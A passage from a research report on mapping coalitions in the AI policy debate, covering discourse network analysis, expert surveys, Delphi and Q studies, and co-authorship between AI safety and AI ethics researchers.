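| Rights group and developer | 4 | 1 | 3 | −2 | −0.44 |
| Rights group and investor | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Developer and investor | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.75 |

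Only two pairs have a positive score, the institute with the rights group and the developer with the investor. The network therefore has two links, and each linked pair is a coalition. With hundreds of actors, nobody could find the groups by eye, so researchers use community detection algorithms, which look for sets of actors with many or strong links among themselves and few to outsiders. One such algorithm repeatedly removes the link that lies on the largest number of shortest routes between actors, until the network splits into separate groups.

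Coding topics alone would have produced a very different map. The institute and the developer would have had the strongest link in the network, because both addressed all five claims and no other pair shared as many.

A score of 0 is ambiguous. The rights group and the investor score 0 because they agree once and disagree once, but two actors who had never spoken about the same claim would also score 0. Researchers therefore also need to look at the separate counts of agreements and disagreements.

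### How platitudes create alliances

All four actors think that AI should benefit everyone. If the researcher looked only at congruence, this claim would link every actor to every other. Three of the six links would have no other basis, including the one between the rights group and the developer, who disagree about everything else they both discussed.

Subtracting conflict solves the problem here only because the list contains a single platitude. If the researcher added "AI should be safe" and "People should be able to trust AI", and all four actors agreed with both, congruence would rise by 2 for every pair. The institute and the developer would then have four agreements and three disagreements, so their score would be positive. Every other pair except the rights group and the developer would also have a positive score, even though no actor had changed its position on tests, liability or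 China.

Claims that nobody disputes are useless for finding coalitions, but a map that leaves them out will hide any real consensus. A researcher who wants to know both where people agree and how they divide should probably report the two separately.

The choice of claims can also separate allies. The institute and the rights group are grouped together in the example because claims 3 and 4 are about policy. If the researcher had added two more claims about the dangers of future systems, and the two actors had disagreed on both, their score would have fallen to 0. AI safety and AI ethics could therefore appear as one coalition or two, depending on how many claims concern laws and how many concern superintelligence.

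### Busy actors, thresholds and time

Dividing by activity makes little difference with four actors, but it can change a real network considerably. Leifeld studied the German debate on pensions from 1993 to 2001, in which 246 organisations made 7,249 statements about 68 proposed solutions in one newspaper. In the raw network for the first half of 2000, the government and the political parties were in the middle and had links to almost everyone. When he divided the links by average activity, several coalitions appeared. His networks for successive years show a dominant coalition splitting in two and then eroding as actors left it for a rival that favoured private pensions. The government introduced private pensions in 2001.

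Researchers often hide weak links to make a diagram readable. When Leifeld drew only the strongest links for the whole period, he got four separate groups. With a lower threshold, he could see how the groups were connected. He offers no rule of thumb for choosing the threshold. Camps may therefore look isolated in a diagram partly because the researcher left out weaker links, although community detection can use all of them.

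The dates of statements help because the meaning of a claim can change over time. The open letter of March 2023 asked for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's best model. Someone making the same request today would be asking developers to abandon years of work. A researcher can account for this by linking only statements made within, say, six months of each other, or by giving less weight to pairs further apart.

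### Climate hearings in the US Congress

*Mapping the ideological networks of American climate politics* (Fisher, Leifeld and Iwaki, 2012) applied the method to 71 congressional hearings on climate change between 2005 and 2008. Republicans controlled Congress for the first two years, when 29 hearings yielded 498 testimonies and statements, and Democrats controlled it for the next two, when 42 hearings yielded 598.

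Coders recorded positions on eight claims, and the published analysis uses three of them: that legislation should regulate carbon dioxide, that such regulation would not hurt the economy, and that the legislation should set up a market in emissions. A speaker could take both sides of the same claim. For example, Peter Orszag, the director of the Congressional Budget Office, told a committee that regulation would bring long-term economic benefits and also that adapting to it would have costs.

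In the Republican Congress, speakers fell into two camps. Republicans and businesses dominated the opposing camp, and Democrats and environmental groups dominated the supporting one. Fisher and colleagues measured each camp's cohesion by its density, the share of all possible links between its members that exist. Density was 0.79 among opponents and 0.67 among supporters. In the Democratic Congress, the clear division disappeared. Density fell to 0.55 among opponents and hardly changed among supporters, at 0.63. Many Republicans, firms and scientists had joined the supporters, and strong links now ran mostly between the old camps.

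Some of this change may reflect who was invited to testify. Fisher and colleagues cite earlier research finding that Democratic Congresses hear more environmental advocates and mainstream scientists, while Republican ones hear mainly from business. They partly address this concern by showing that consensus grew even more among members of Congress than among outside organisations. However, members also choose whether to speak.

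The choice of three claims also matters. Fisher and colleagues found the most consensus on the economic claim. *Up and Down With… Polarisation?* (Leifeld and Fisher, 2025) summarises another analysis of the same change, by Fisher, Leifeld and a different colleague. According to that summary, the change came from agreement on the science, while economic questions still divided people. The science claims were among the five that the 2012 article had left out. Both analyses point to less polarisation overall, but a negotiator would have drawn opposite conclusions from them about where agreement was possible.

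### Coal in German newspapers

*Analyzing transitions through the lens of discourse networks* (Markard, Rinscheid and Widdel, 2021) follows the argument over coal power in Germany through 610 articles from two national newspapers, one fairly friendly to the country's shift to renewable energy and the other more critical. The articles ran from January 2000 to July 2020, when parliament voted to end coal power by 2038.

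Markard and colleagues coded ten storylines in five opposed pairs. For example, they paired "Coal is expensive" with "Coal is cheap", and "Coal is not needed" with "Coal is reliable". They linked two actors if they shared at least one storyline. Because the storylines were paired this way, a coalition for coal and a coalition against it were to be expected. The useful result was how differently the two coalitions developed.

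The anti-coal coalition stayed together, mainly around the storyline that coal is bad for the climate. The pro-coal coalition's density fell from 0.80 until 2013 to between 0.48 and 0.57 afterwards, partly because some members talked about a secure electricity supply and others about miners' jobs. It also lost powerful members. The economics ministry had joined the anti-coal coalition by early 2019, and the governments of the mining states later accepted the phase-out and bargained over compensation.

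These densities probably make the coalitions look a little more distinct than they were. Some actors used storylines from both sides. Before measuring cohesion, Markard and colleagues assigned each of these actors to the side whose storylines it used more, which removed the bridges between the coalitions.

The anti-coal coalition won the vote, but the other side shaped much of the law. The word "climate" appears only three times in the law's 50 pages. The law mentions the need for cheap electricity and phases coal out more slowly than a government commission had proposed. Parliament also passed a second law to support the mining regions. Counting who says what in newspapers would not have predicted this influence. Markard and colleagues suggest that ties to policymakers and seats on expert commissions may explain it. They also warn that arguments can succeed because circumstances change.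 Once wind and solar power were cheap, it became easier to argue that Germany did not need coal.

### Artificial intelligence in Germany

The largest application to AI also covers Germany. In *Defining artificial intelligence as a policy problem*, Lemke, Trein and Varone (2024) coded 6,421 statements from around the time of the government's November 2018 AI strategy: 2,081 from parliamentary debates, 3,762 from a government consultation and 578 from newspapers.

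Most actors treated AI as a matter of technology and innovation, and linked it to government operations, international cooperation and the economy. Consumer protection, work and education received less attention. Actors also tended to link AI to their usual topics. The health ministry connected it to health and the transport ministry to transport. In parliament, the Greens connected it to the environment, and the far-right Alternative für Deutschland to crime.

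Lemke and colleagues recorded which policy issue each statement linked to AI, but not whether the speaker agreed with any particular claim. Their network therefore shows which issues actors raised, but cannot identify coalitions. In the parliamentary network, for example, both Alternative für Deutschland and the left-wing party Die Linke were strongly linked to civil rights. The network would look the same even if the two parties wanted entirely different things.

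The choice of texts also strongly affected who appeared. According to Lemke's summary for reframe[Tech], a German project on algorithms and the common good, 91 organisations took part in the consultation, including 45 companies and business groups and seven public interest groups. A researcher who used only the consultation might conclude that hardly anyone in Germany worried about the social effects of AI, when the people who did may have spoken elsewhere. Newspapers have a different bias, towards conflict, because it attracts readers.

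In a companion study, Lemke and colleagues also compared the agendas of these venues over time. They report that the issues discussed in parliament and in newspapers became more alike between November 2018 and November 2019. The consultation happened only once, so they could compare it with the other two venues but not follow it over time. A year is also a short period in which to establish a trend. Convergence here means that people increasingly discussed the same issues, and they could have disagreed more and more about those issues over the same period.

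### Since ChatGPT

All these German statements were made before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, after which parliaments began to discuss extinction and newspapers began to cover it on their front pages. Several later studies use material that would suit a discourse network but analyse it in other ways.

The closest study is *Game changer*, which examines testimony to the US Congress and AI manifestos from 2023. It combines a reading of the topics with semantic network analysis, which typically links words or ideas that occur together, and finds sharp divisions among several pro-technology and pro-rights groups. If each side does contain several groups, the debate is more than a simple contest between industry and its critics. But these networks link ideas rather than actors who hold the same position, so we cannot read coalitions directly from them.

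*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) covers six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. It codes the testimony statement by statement, as a discourse network requires, but groups the statements into themes to study industry's influence. Also recording whether each speaker agreed or disagreed with a fixed list of claims would turn much the same material into a network comparable with the one for climate.

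*The AI Regulation Agenda in Traditional Mass Media*, by Trein, Maggetti and colleagues, uses automated content analysis to study 8,608 news articles from France, Germany, Switzerland and the United States, published between January 2020 and July 2025. Articles about innovation and growth tended to favour self-regulation, while those about risks and ethics tended towards stricter rules. This suggests two familiar sides, although a growing number of articles tried to reconcile them. The unit of analysis is the article, however, and one article may quote a minister, a company and a campaigner who all disagree.

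Evidence on whether ChatGPT changed how people talk about AI is mixed. *Post-GPT Policy*, by Kajava, Öhman and colleagues, examines shifts in how European Union (EU) policy documents and news articles discussed risk around the time of ChatGPT's release. But Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer found that the European Parliament's narratives about AI hardly changed between 2020 and 2024, according to *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by CAIS, the German internet research centre where Goldmann works. Parliament kept describing AI as something that coordinated regulation could govern. Older maps of official debates may therefore be less outdated than one would expect, at least in Brussels.

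One study from outside this group does look for coalitions. In *What Survives Legalisation?*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Lake (2026) clustered submissions to the EU's 2020 consultation on AI by the beliefs they expressed. The clusters cut across industry, civil society and public authorities, so an organisation's type was a poor guide to its views. Lake also found that beliefs about oversight and administrative responsibility were more visible in the EU's AI Act of 2024 than broad moral or strategic claims, much as the climate argument left little trace in Germany's coal law. These submissions predate ChatGPT too, and clustering them does not show whether the submitters worked together, as members of an advocacy coalition must.

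Labour is probably the main obstacle to mapping the current debate as a proper network, because people have to read and code thousands of statements. Language models can now do some of this work. *Stakeholder Suite* (2025) describes a system that finds relevant paragraphs, extracts the arguments and classifies each actor's stance. The paper reports high accuracy in classifying stances in tests on disputes over energy projects. The system also uses a language model to reject arguments that the source does not support, but this check sometimes discards valid ones when the context is ambiguous. If it discards hedged statements, a debate could look more divided than it is, because those statements may be the ones that connect two sides.

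### What if people don't mean what they say?

Public statements may be strategic, and critics of AI companies argue that talk of extinction is a prime example. Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this argument in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decision-making. He compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies do something new by drawing attention to enormous future dangers, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built.

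His evidence is mostly about timing and consistency. In March 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, executives including Elon Musk called for a moratorium that none of them observed. In September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning and then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. A few months later, he says, she pushed to weaken the AI Act.

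This shows that the warning was useful to companies, but not that they disbelieved it. An executive could have signed the statement of May 2023 and kept building AI whether or not they believed the warning. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed the story worked than that they had a secret plan. The argument also does not explain why people with no AI company to protect signed the statement.

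The objection matters less for discourse network analysis than it first seems to, because the method maps who sides with whom in public, and a storyline can unite people whether or not they are sincere. Much as Kayser-Bril would expect, the invented developer warns about losing control of AI while opposing compulsory tests and liability. It scores −0.20 with the safety institute and 0.75 with the investor, so the network does not show it as the institute's ally. Researchers could use a real network to test part of his argument by checking whether companies that warn of extinction reject specific rules about present harms more often than other companies do.

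The dates of public statements can also help test whether they report stable beliefs. Leifeld and Fisher examined 1,150 testimonies to Congress and 5,256 newspaper articles from four closely contested states, mostly from 2013 to early 2017, to measure how polarised the climate debate was each week. In Congress, polarisation peaked between May and September 2015, during the fight over President Obama's plan to cut emissions from power stations, and then fell. It should have risen steadily if politicians were simply becoming more extreme in their beliefs. It was low during a devastating typhoon and when major scientific reports came out. Leifeld and Fisher conclude that politicians amplify their differences when they have an opponent to blame. They matched events to peaks by eye, and their measure rises when more people take part, so it mixes polarisation with attention. Even so, stable beliefs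 alone can hardly explain the rise and fall.

*Ground-truthing political elites in the public sphere* (Henrichsen, Leifeld and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. It compares what the same American political actors said about the same climate questions in surveys, in testimony to Congress and on social media, and finds that their answers differed systematically between these settings. Leifeld and Fisher attribute the differences to how much taking a position could harm an actor in front of each audience.

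A map of the AI debate should therefore compare public statements with confidential Q-sorts and interviews from some of the same people. If an executive who warns of extinction on stage privately places that statement near the middle of the grid, Kayser-Bril's suspicion becomes much more plausible. If the executive places it at the far right of the grid, the suspicion weakens but doesn't disappear, because so few people run leading AI companies that any of them might reasonably doubt their Q-sort would stay anonymous.

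## What do surveys and Q studies show about how views on AI group together?

People may answer an anonymous questionnaire more frankly than they speak to a committee or a journalist, and researchers can send one to people nobody quotes. Several teams have surveyed AI experts this way. One survey's results support a weaker conclusion than the split into two camps that they appear to show.

### Two clusters of beliefs

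In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) investigated why some experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 99% and others close to zero. Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The 111 who replied rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

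| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| 2. Some AIs may have a welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| 3. Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| 4. Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
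| 5. Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| 6. We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| 7. Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| 8. Work on safety is often a waste of time and a brake on progress | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| 9. Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

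Field calculated how strongly answers to each pair of statements correlated, then drew a network of the strongest correlations. Statements 4, 5 and 6 formed one cluster, which Field called "AI as controllable tool". Statements 7 and 9 formed the other, "AI as uncontrollable agent". Field describes the two clusters as distinct worldviews among experts.

But Field correlated the statements, as in R methodology, rather than sorting the people, so the clusters are sets of beliefs that tend to go together. The same network could come from experts spread continuously from relaxed to worried, with most near the middle. The links can also be fairly weak, because Field drew one wherever a correlation reached 0.25. At that level, the answers to one statement account for only about 6% of the variation in the answers to the other.

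The percentages show that many people held views from both clusters. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% of them agreed both that catastrophic risks are overstated (43%) and that technical researchers should be concerned about them (77%), since the two figures add up to 120%. These beliefs are compatible, just as someone can think that newspapers exaggerate the danger of flying and still want aircraft engineers to worry about crashes.

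Safety researchers made up only 9.3% of the sample. The percentages for the four career groups fit a total of 86 answers, which would mean eight safety researchers. Most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship that also supported the study. Their average of 1.29 on the off switch is very low, but it is based on the answers of a few colleagues. A few people with extreme answers can also strengthen the correlations in a small sample.

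The survey could hardly have found an AI ethics camp. Field took its statements from the main objections that a language model extracted from 42 interviews in which AI researchers responded to arguments for existential risk. None of the nine statements mentions discrimination, surveillance or the power of companies, so a person who cares most about those things would probably look like a sceptic. At least one such person took part, and wrote in a free-text answer that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

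Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. In the survey, 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation. Respondents who knew the term better were a little less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23), but this could equally mean that worried people read more about the subject. Field also randomly gave each participant one of four short texts, three warnings and a news article that did not mention AGI, and opinions hardly changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result does not support the idea that sceptics only need better information.

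Among the people who replied, beliefs about whether AI can be controlled, how serious its risks are and how soon anyone should build AGI tended to go together.

### Accepting a risk and putting it first

A much larger survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), seems at first to contradict Field's 77%. In the summer of 2024, the team invited almost 100,000 researchers with recent AI papers to take part, and analysed 4,260 responses. One open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, and only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk.

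The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. Field asked whether people accept that a risk deserves concern, while O'Donovan and colleagues asked which worry comes first. Few homeowners would name fire as their main worry about their house, but nearly all would agree that electricians should be concerned about it. "Catastrophic" is also broader than "existential", and it is easy for an expert to agree that researchers in general should be concerned.

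O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the attention that extinction receives. It is one, but the concerns of AI ethics had only slightly larger shares in the same table: bias 4.5%, privacy 4.0%, the concentration of power 3.9% and inequality 3.8%. Nearly every share is small because the survey counted one worry per person and used 51 categories. The largest categories were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

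The 3% figure also depends on how the coders defined their categories. Karanam, the survey's main coder, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future systems. Alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) were separate categories. Together with existential risk, they total at most 10.4%, about as much as malicious use, and possibly less because the coders could give one answer up to three codes.

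Some of the survey's closed questions reveal more about how views combine. 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Respondents who believed this were more likely than those who did not to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), and much less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). They were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. This fits Fisher and Severini's decision to put people who fear AGI and people who welcome it in the same camp. It fits Field's two worldviews less well, because people there who wanted AGI soon also tended to believe that its risks are overstated. But the percentages don't show whether the believers who worry about existential risk or alignment are the same people as those who want AI developed quickly.

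People working in companies were more likely than those in universities to say that the public worries too much about AI, but Karanam reports that about the same share of each group named existential risk. Gender made a clearer difference on bias, which 8% of women and 4% of men named as a worry.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a normal technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. That seems too strong when half of them think AGI is inevitable. A researcher may worry most about fraud this year and still expect AI to transform society later. The survey is also more than two years old, and AI systems have improved so much since then that researchers' worries, and how they rank them, may have changed.

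### Twenty-four risks without a clear favourite

Experts also do not converge much when they can name three risks instead of one. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, people answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds, see one another's answers and reasons between rounds, and can change their minds. This one had three rounds, and 214 people completed them all.

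Each expert chose three top concerns from a list of 24 risks. They most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6% each). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so experts picked even the most common concern at only about twice the rate expected by chance. The top five include both concerns usually assigned to AI safety and concerns usually assigned to AI ethics.

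The experts also judged how bad each risk would be by 2030 by dividing 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this for two futures, one in which governments and organisations carry on as now and one in which they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. In the first future, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and for weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%). With efforts to reduce the risks, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

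These numbers match the fears of AI safety researchers less closely than they seem to, because the study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy. Fraud could pass the financial threshold without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues raised that threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test because some AI risks already cost more than that in a year. They warn that specialists who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

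These averages could be consistent with two separate camps. If half the experts had cared only about dangerous capabilities and weapons, and the other half only about power and disinformation, the list of top concerns might look much the same. The severity ratings cannot rule this out, because the experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, and someone who rated misalignment may not have rated discrimination. But everyone answered the question about top concerns, and the data are public, so a researcher could check whether people who chose dangerous capabilities tended not to choose the centralisation of power.

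### Agreement that someone else should act

The experts in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study agreed more readily about who was vulnerable or responsible than about probabilities. They rated seven kinds of actor, such as developers, governments and users, on how vulnerable each was to a risk and how responsible each was for dealing with it. A rating counted as consensus only if at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. For nearly every risk, the experts put the main responsibility on the developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. They thought users and the general public were the most vulnerable, but at most moderately responsible.

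Agreement was strongest at the extremes. Among ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81% met the consensus rule, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Saeri and colleagues think that better evidence could settle most disputes about vulnerability, while disputes about responsibility, such as how much to blame a company that only supplies computing power, depend on values. They did not ask which measures would work, so two people could both rate governments as highly responsible even if one wanted a ban on large models and the other wanted better consumer protection.

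Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, came closer to that question with a smaller study of European AI policy. They used a Policy Delphi, a variant of the Delphi method meant to bring out disagreements rather than produce consensus. Of 203 people invited in April 2024, 29 took part in at least one of two rounds. Most were academics, policymakers or members of think tanks and campaign groups.

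In the first round, 86% wanted strong global institutions for governing AI by the end of the decade, but only 28% thought them likely. In the second, 80% disagreed that the European Union should keep relying on industry to regulate itself. Only one of the 19 people in that round worked in the industry, which makes the 80% figure weaker evidence.

Ojanen and colleagues also used a much looser consensus rule. They recorded high consensus when 80% of the answers fell into two neighbouring categories, even if one of them was "neutral". When asked whether governments would severely restrict ever larger models within a few years, 41% of the experts were neutral and 41% said it was unlikely, so this counted as high consensus. They divided more evenly on whether such restrictions would be a good thing, with 48% in favour, 24% against and the rest neutral. The study cannot show whether discussion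 brought anyone closer, because the second round had different questions and only 12 of its participants had taken part in the first.

The experts gave similar scores for the size of AI's risks, but their comments showed that some were thinking of harms to society over the next few years and others of existential danger. This is the study's most useful finding for a map of the AI debate, since the scores alone would have suggested agreement. The experts also disagreed about whether international cooperation should focus on the safety of the most advanced systems. One participant called talk of safety "partly reductive", but said it was the framework that could make international cooperation possible. In Hajer's terms, this person was willing to use a storyline without fully believing in it.

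### Forecasts, causes and values

If experts can give the same score for different reasons, it helps to compare the reasons directly. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) does this using the Lex Fridman podcast's long interviews with scientists and technology executives. The study's latest version covers 491 episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026.

The researchers had language models summarise what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, then break the summaries into conclusions and their premises. Each premise was one of five types: a fact about the present or past, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement. On three topics, the researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different guest, whether or not the two guests had ever met. The models first assessed whether one person could hold both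 conclusions. If not, they identified the conflicting premises and picked out the root disagreements, those that did not depend on any other.

The bracketed figures in the table give each type's share of all the premises the two sides used. If the first number is higher than the bracketed one, that type of premise causes a disproportionate share of the trouble.

| | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
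|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs compared | 9,182 | 2,358 | 1,030 |
| Pairs whose conclusions conflict | 82.0% | 36.9% | 25.7% |
| Root disagreements about causes | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| About forecasts | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| About facts | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| About values | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 33.4% (25.6%), including disagreements that are not roots |

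About two-thirds of the root disagreements on existential risk are about causes and forecasts. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable. But LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures, while Yampolskiy thinks there may be no second chance after a failure. Forecasters who spent months trying to resolve a similar dispute also traced it mainly to predictions and causal models.

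Values and definitions caused a larger share of the disagreement about relationships with AI than about other topics, though the difference was not statistically significant. For example, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, argued that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute her results, but doubted that comfort from a machine was the kind of good she thought it was.

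Most pairs of optimists and pessimists did not contradict each other about jobs and relationships. For example, AI may both create new kinds of work and widen inequality, though people who make these two claims sound like opponents. Some guests gave both optimistic and pessimistic conclusions.

The study does not show how people group together. Koçak and colleagues set up the two sides in advance and treated each topic separately, so we do not learn whether pessimists about extinction are also pessimists about jobs. One host chose all the guests. The comparison has no obvious place for people who object to the terms of the debate, such as those who think talk of extinction distracts from discrimination. About 42% of the value judgements were unstated, so the models had to infer them. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but their review did not test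 the comparison between speakers.

The small role of values here may be surprising, because researchers have long used values to explain disputes about risk. In 1982 the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky proposed what became the cultural theory of risk, arguing that people notice the dangers that count against a way of life they already dislike. They described ways of life along two axes, "group" (how strongly people belong to a collective) and "grid" (how far rank and rules govern what they may do). An egalitarian who distrusts large companies will readily believe that a factory's smoke is harmful, since the harm is a reason to restrain the company. An individualist who dislikes regulation has an incentive to doubt it.

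In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O’Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on AI. In spring 2021, they surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 students who had just finished a graduate course in AI. They measured individualism (the belief that people should look after themselves without interference from society), egalitarianism (a preference for greater equality between groups), and general caution and scepticism about technology. Then they asked about AI in general and about six uses, such as medical diagnosis, predictive policing and autonomous weapons.

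For the public sample, they compared a statistical model that allowed these four values to influence attitudes to AI with one that did not. The first fitted people's answers better, even though both accounted for age, education, political orientation and other characteristics. They conclude that all four values are important drivers of attitudes. Expecting to benefit from AI influenced whether people supported its use, but not whether they wanted it governed.

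Part of this is close to circular, because the measure of scepticism included the statement that technology "has become dangerous and unmanageable". People who agreed with that would be unlikely to feel warmly about AI. The findings on individualism and egalitarianism are more interesting because those questions were not about technology. Even so, the model assumes that values shape opinions about AI and not the reverse. None of the six uses of AI in the survey involved losing control of it, and the survey took place before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT.

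This evidence is compatible with the podcast study. Koçak and colleagues looked at where arguments diverge, while cultural theory addresses why people find one argument more convincing than another. Two guests can disagree only about forecasts, yet each may have picked the forecast that suits their view of government and business. In that case, better evidence about AI progress would change fewer minds than we would expect from the table.

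### Q studies of particular uses of AI

Researchers have also used Q-methodology to study views on AI, though for particular applications. One study covers trust in AI among Estonian civil servants. *Safety, privacy, or both* (Ezzeddine, Bayerl and Gibson, 2023) examines what citizens think about police use of AI. The usual account of that subject divides people into those who value privacy and those who value security.

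Ezzeddine and colleagues had 43 people in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands sort nine statements, and found five viewpoints. The table gives some of the scores.

| Statement (shortened) | Privacy First (10 people) | Safety First (7) | Protective AI (10) | Not Me (6) | Anti-Surveillance (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I may falsify my data online, even if police AI becomes less accurate | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
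| Police AI may monitor me online for safety, but never offline | −2 | +2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| To escape police AI, I have to accept avoiding public spaces | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Destroying face-recognition cameras is fine if they lead to biased over-policing | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 | +1 |
| I may ask family and friends never to post pictures of me | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +2 |

When we correlate the full rankings of Privacy First and Anti-Surveillance, the result is exactly 0, although an observer would probably put them in the same camp. People in the first group protect themselves by hiding, and accept that this may mean staying away from festivals and airports, while those in the second refuse to stay away and would rather break the camera. Privacy First and Safety First, the supposed opposites, correlate at −0.33, a mild opposition that is within the range expected by chance for nine statements.

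All five viewpoints supported asking family and friends not to post pictures, but the interviews show that this consensus had little to do with the police. One participant agreed but said the statement had nothing to do with police AI, and another would make the request for other reasons. The statement about monitoring has a similar problem because it makes two claims. A person might reject it because they oppose all monitoring or because they see no difference between online and offline life.

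The researchers conclude that personal experience matters more than nationality or membership of a professional group. Their figures leave some room for doubt, because none of the 16 Dutch participants, whom they had recruited for their expertise in cybersecurity, held the Safety First view.

A more serious difficulty is that the study used only nine statements, so a loading has to reach 0.65 to be significant even at the looser 5% level. Ezzeddine and colleagues accepted loadings above 0.39, which is the 1% threshold if the formula is given the number of participants (43) instead of the number of statements. Some people may therefore have been assigned to a viewpoint by chance. The statistical tests also gave different numbers of viewpoints, and one gave three. The researchers kept five because three would have left out nine of the 43 participants.

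## How separate are AI safety and AI ethics research?

Every paper shows who wrote it and what they were working on, so researchers can study how separate AI safety and AI ethics are without a survey. One team looked at who writes with whom and reported a schism between the two fields. Another compared the topics studied in each field and found a good deal of overlap.

### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords (such as "loss of control") or 102 ethics keywords (such as "algorithmic bias"), then used a language model to discard those that were mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

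Roytburg and Miller also used the keywords to label papers. A paper with only safety keywords counted as pure safety, one with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and one with both as mixed. They labelled each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers together. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 27% were pure safety, 22% pure ethics and 51% mixed.

They then drew a network of these 4,564 people, with a tie between any two who had written a paper together, and measured its homophily, the tendency of people to connect with others like themselves:

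homophily = ties between authors in the same category / all ties

The result was 83.1%, which Roytburg and Miller take to mean that more than four out of five collaborations are between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics.

This figure needs a comparison, because if 95% of researchers worked in one field, most ties would fall inside it even if everyone chose co-authors at random. Roytburg and Miller therefore compared the real network with two kinds of randomised network. In one, they kept all the ties but shuffled the researchers' labels. In the other, they kept each researcher's number of ties but changed whom the ties led to. The real network was far more homophilous than either kind. We estimate from the published figures that random pairing would put about 51% of ties within a field.

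### What the 83% counts

It is hard to see how four-fifths of the ties could be between exclusive specialists if half the authors were mixed. Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they handled mixed authors, but we can work out part of the answer from their figures.

They report that 73.5% of safety authors' ties and 68.2% of ethics authors' ties stay within the group. For every tie that crosses between the groups, there are therefore 73.5/26.5 = 2.77 ties within safety and 68.2/31.8 = 2.14 within ethics. If the network contains no other ties, its homophily is

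(2.77 + 2.14)/(2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 0.831

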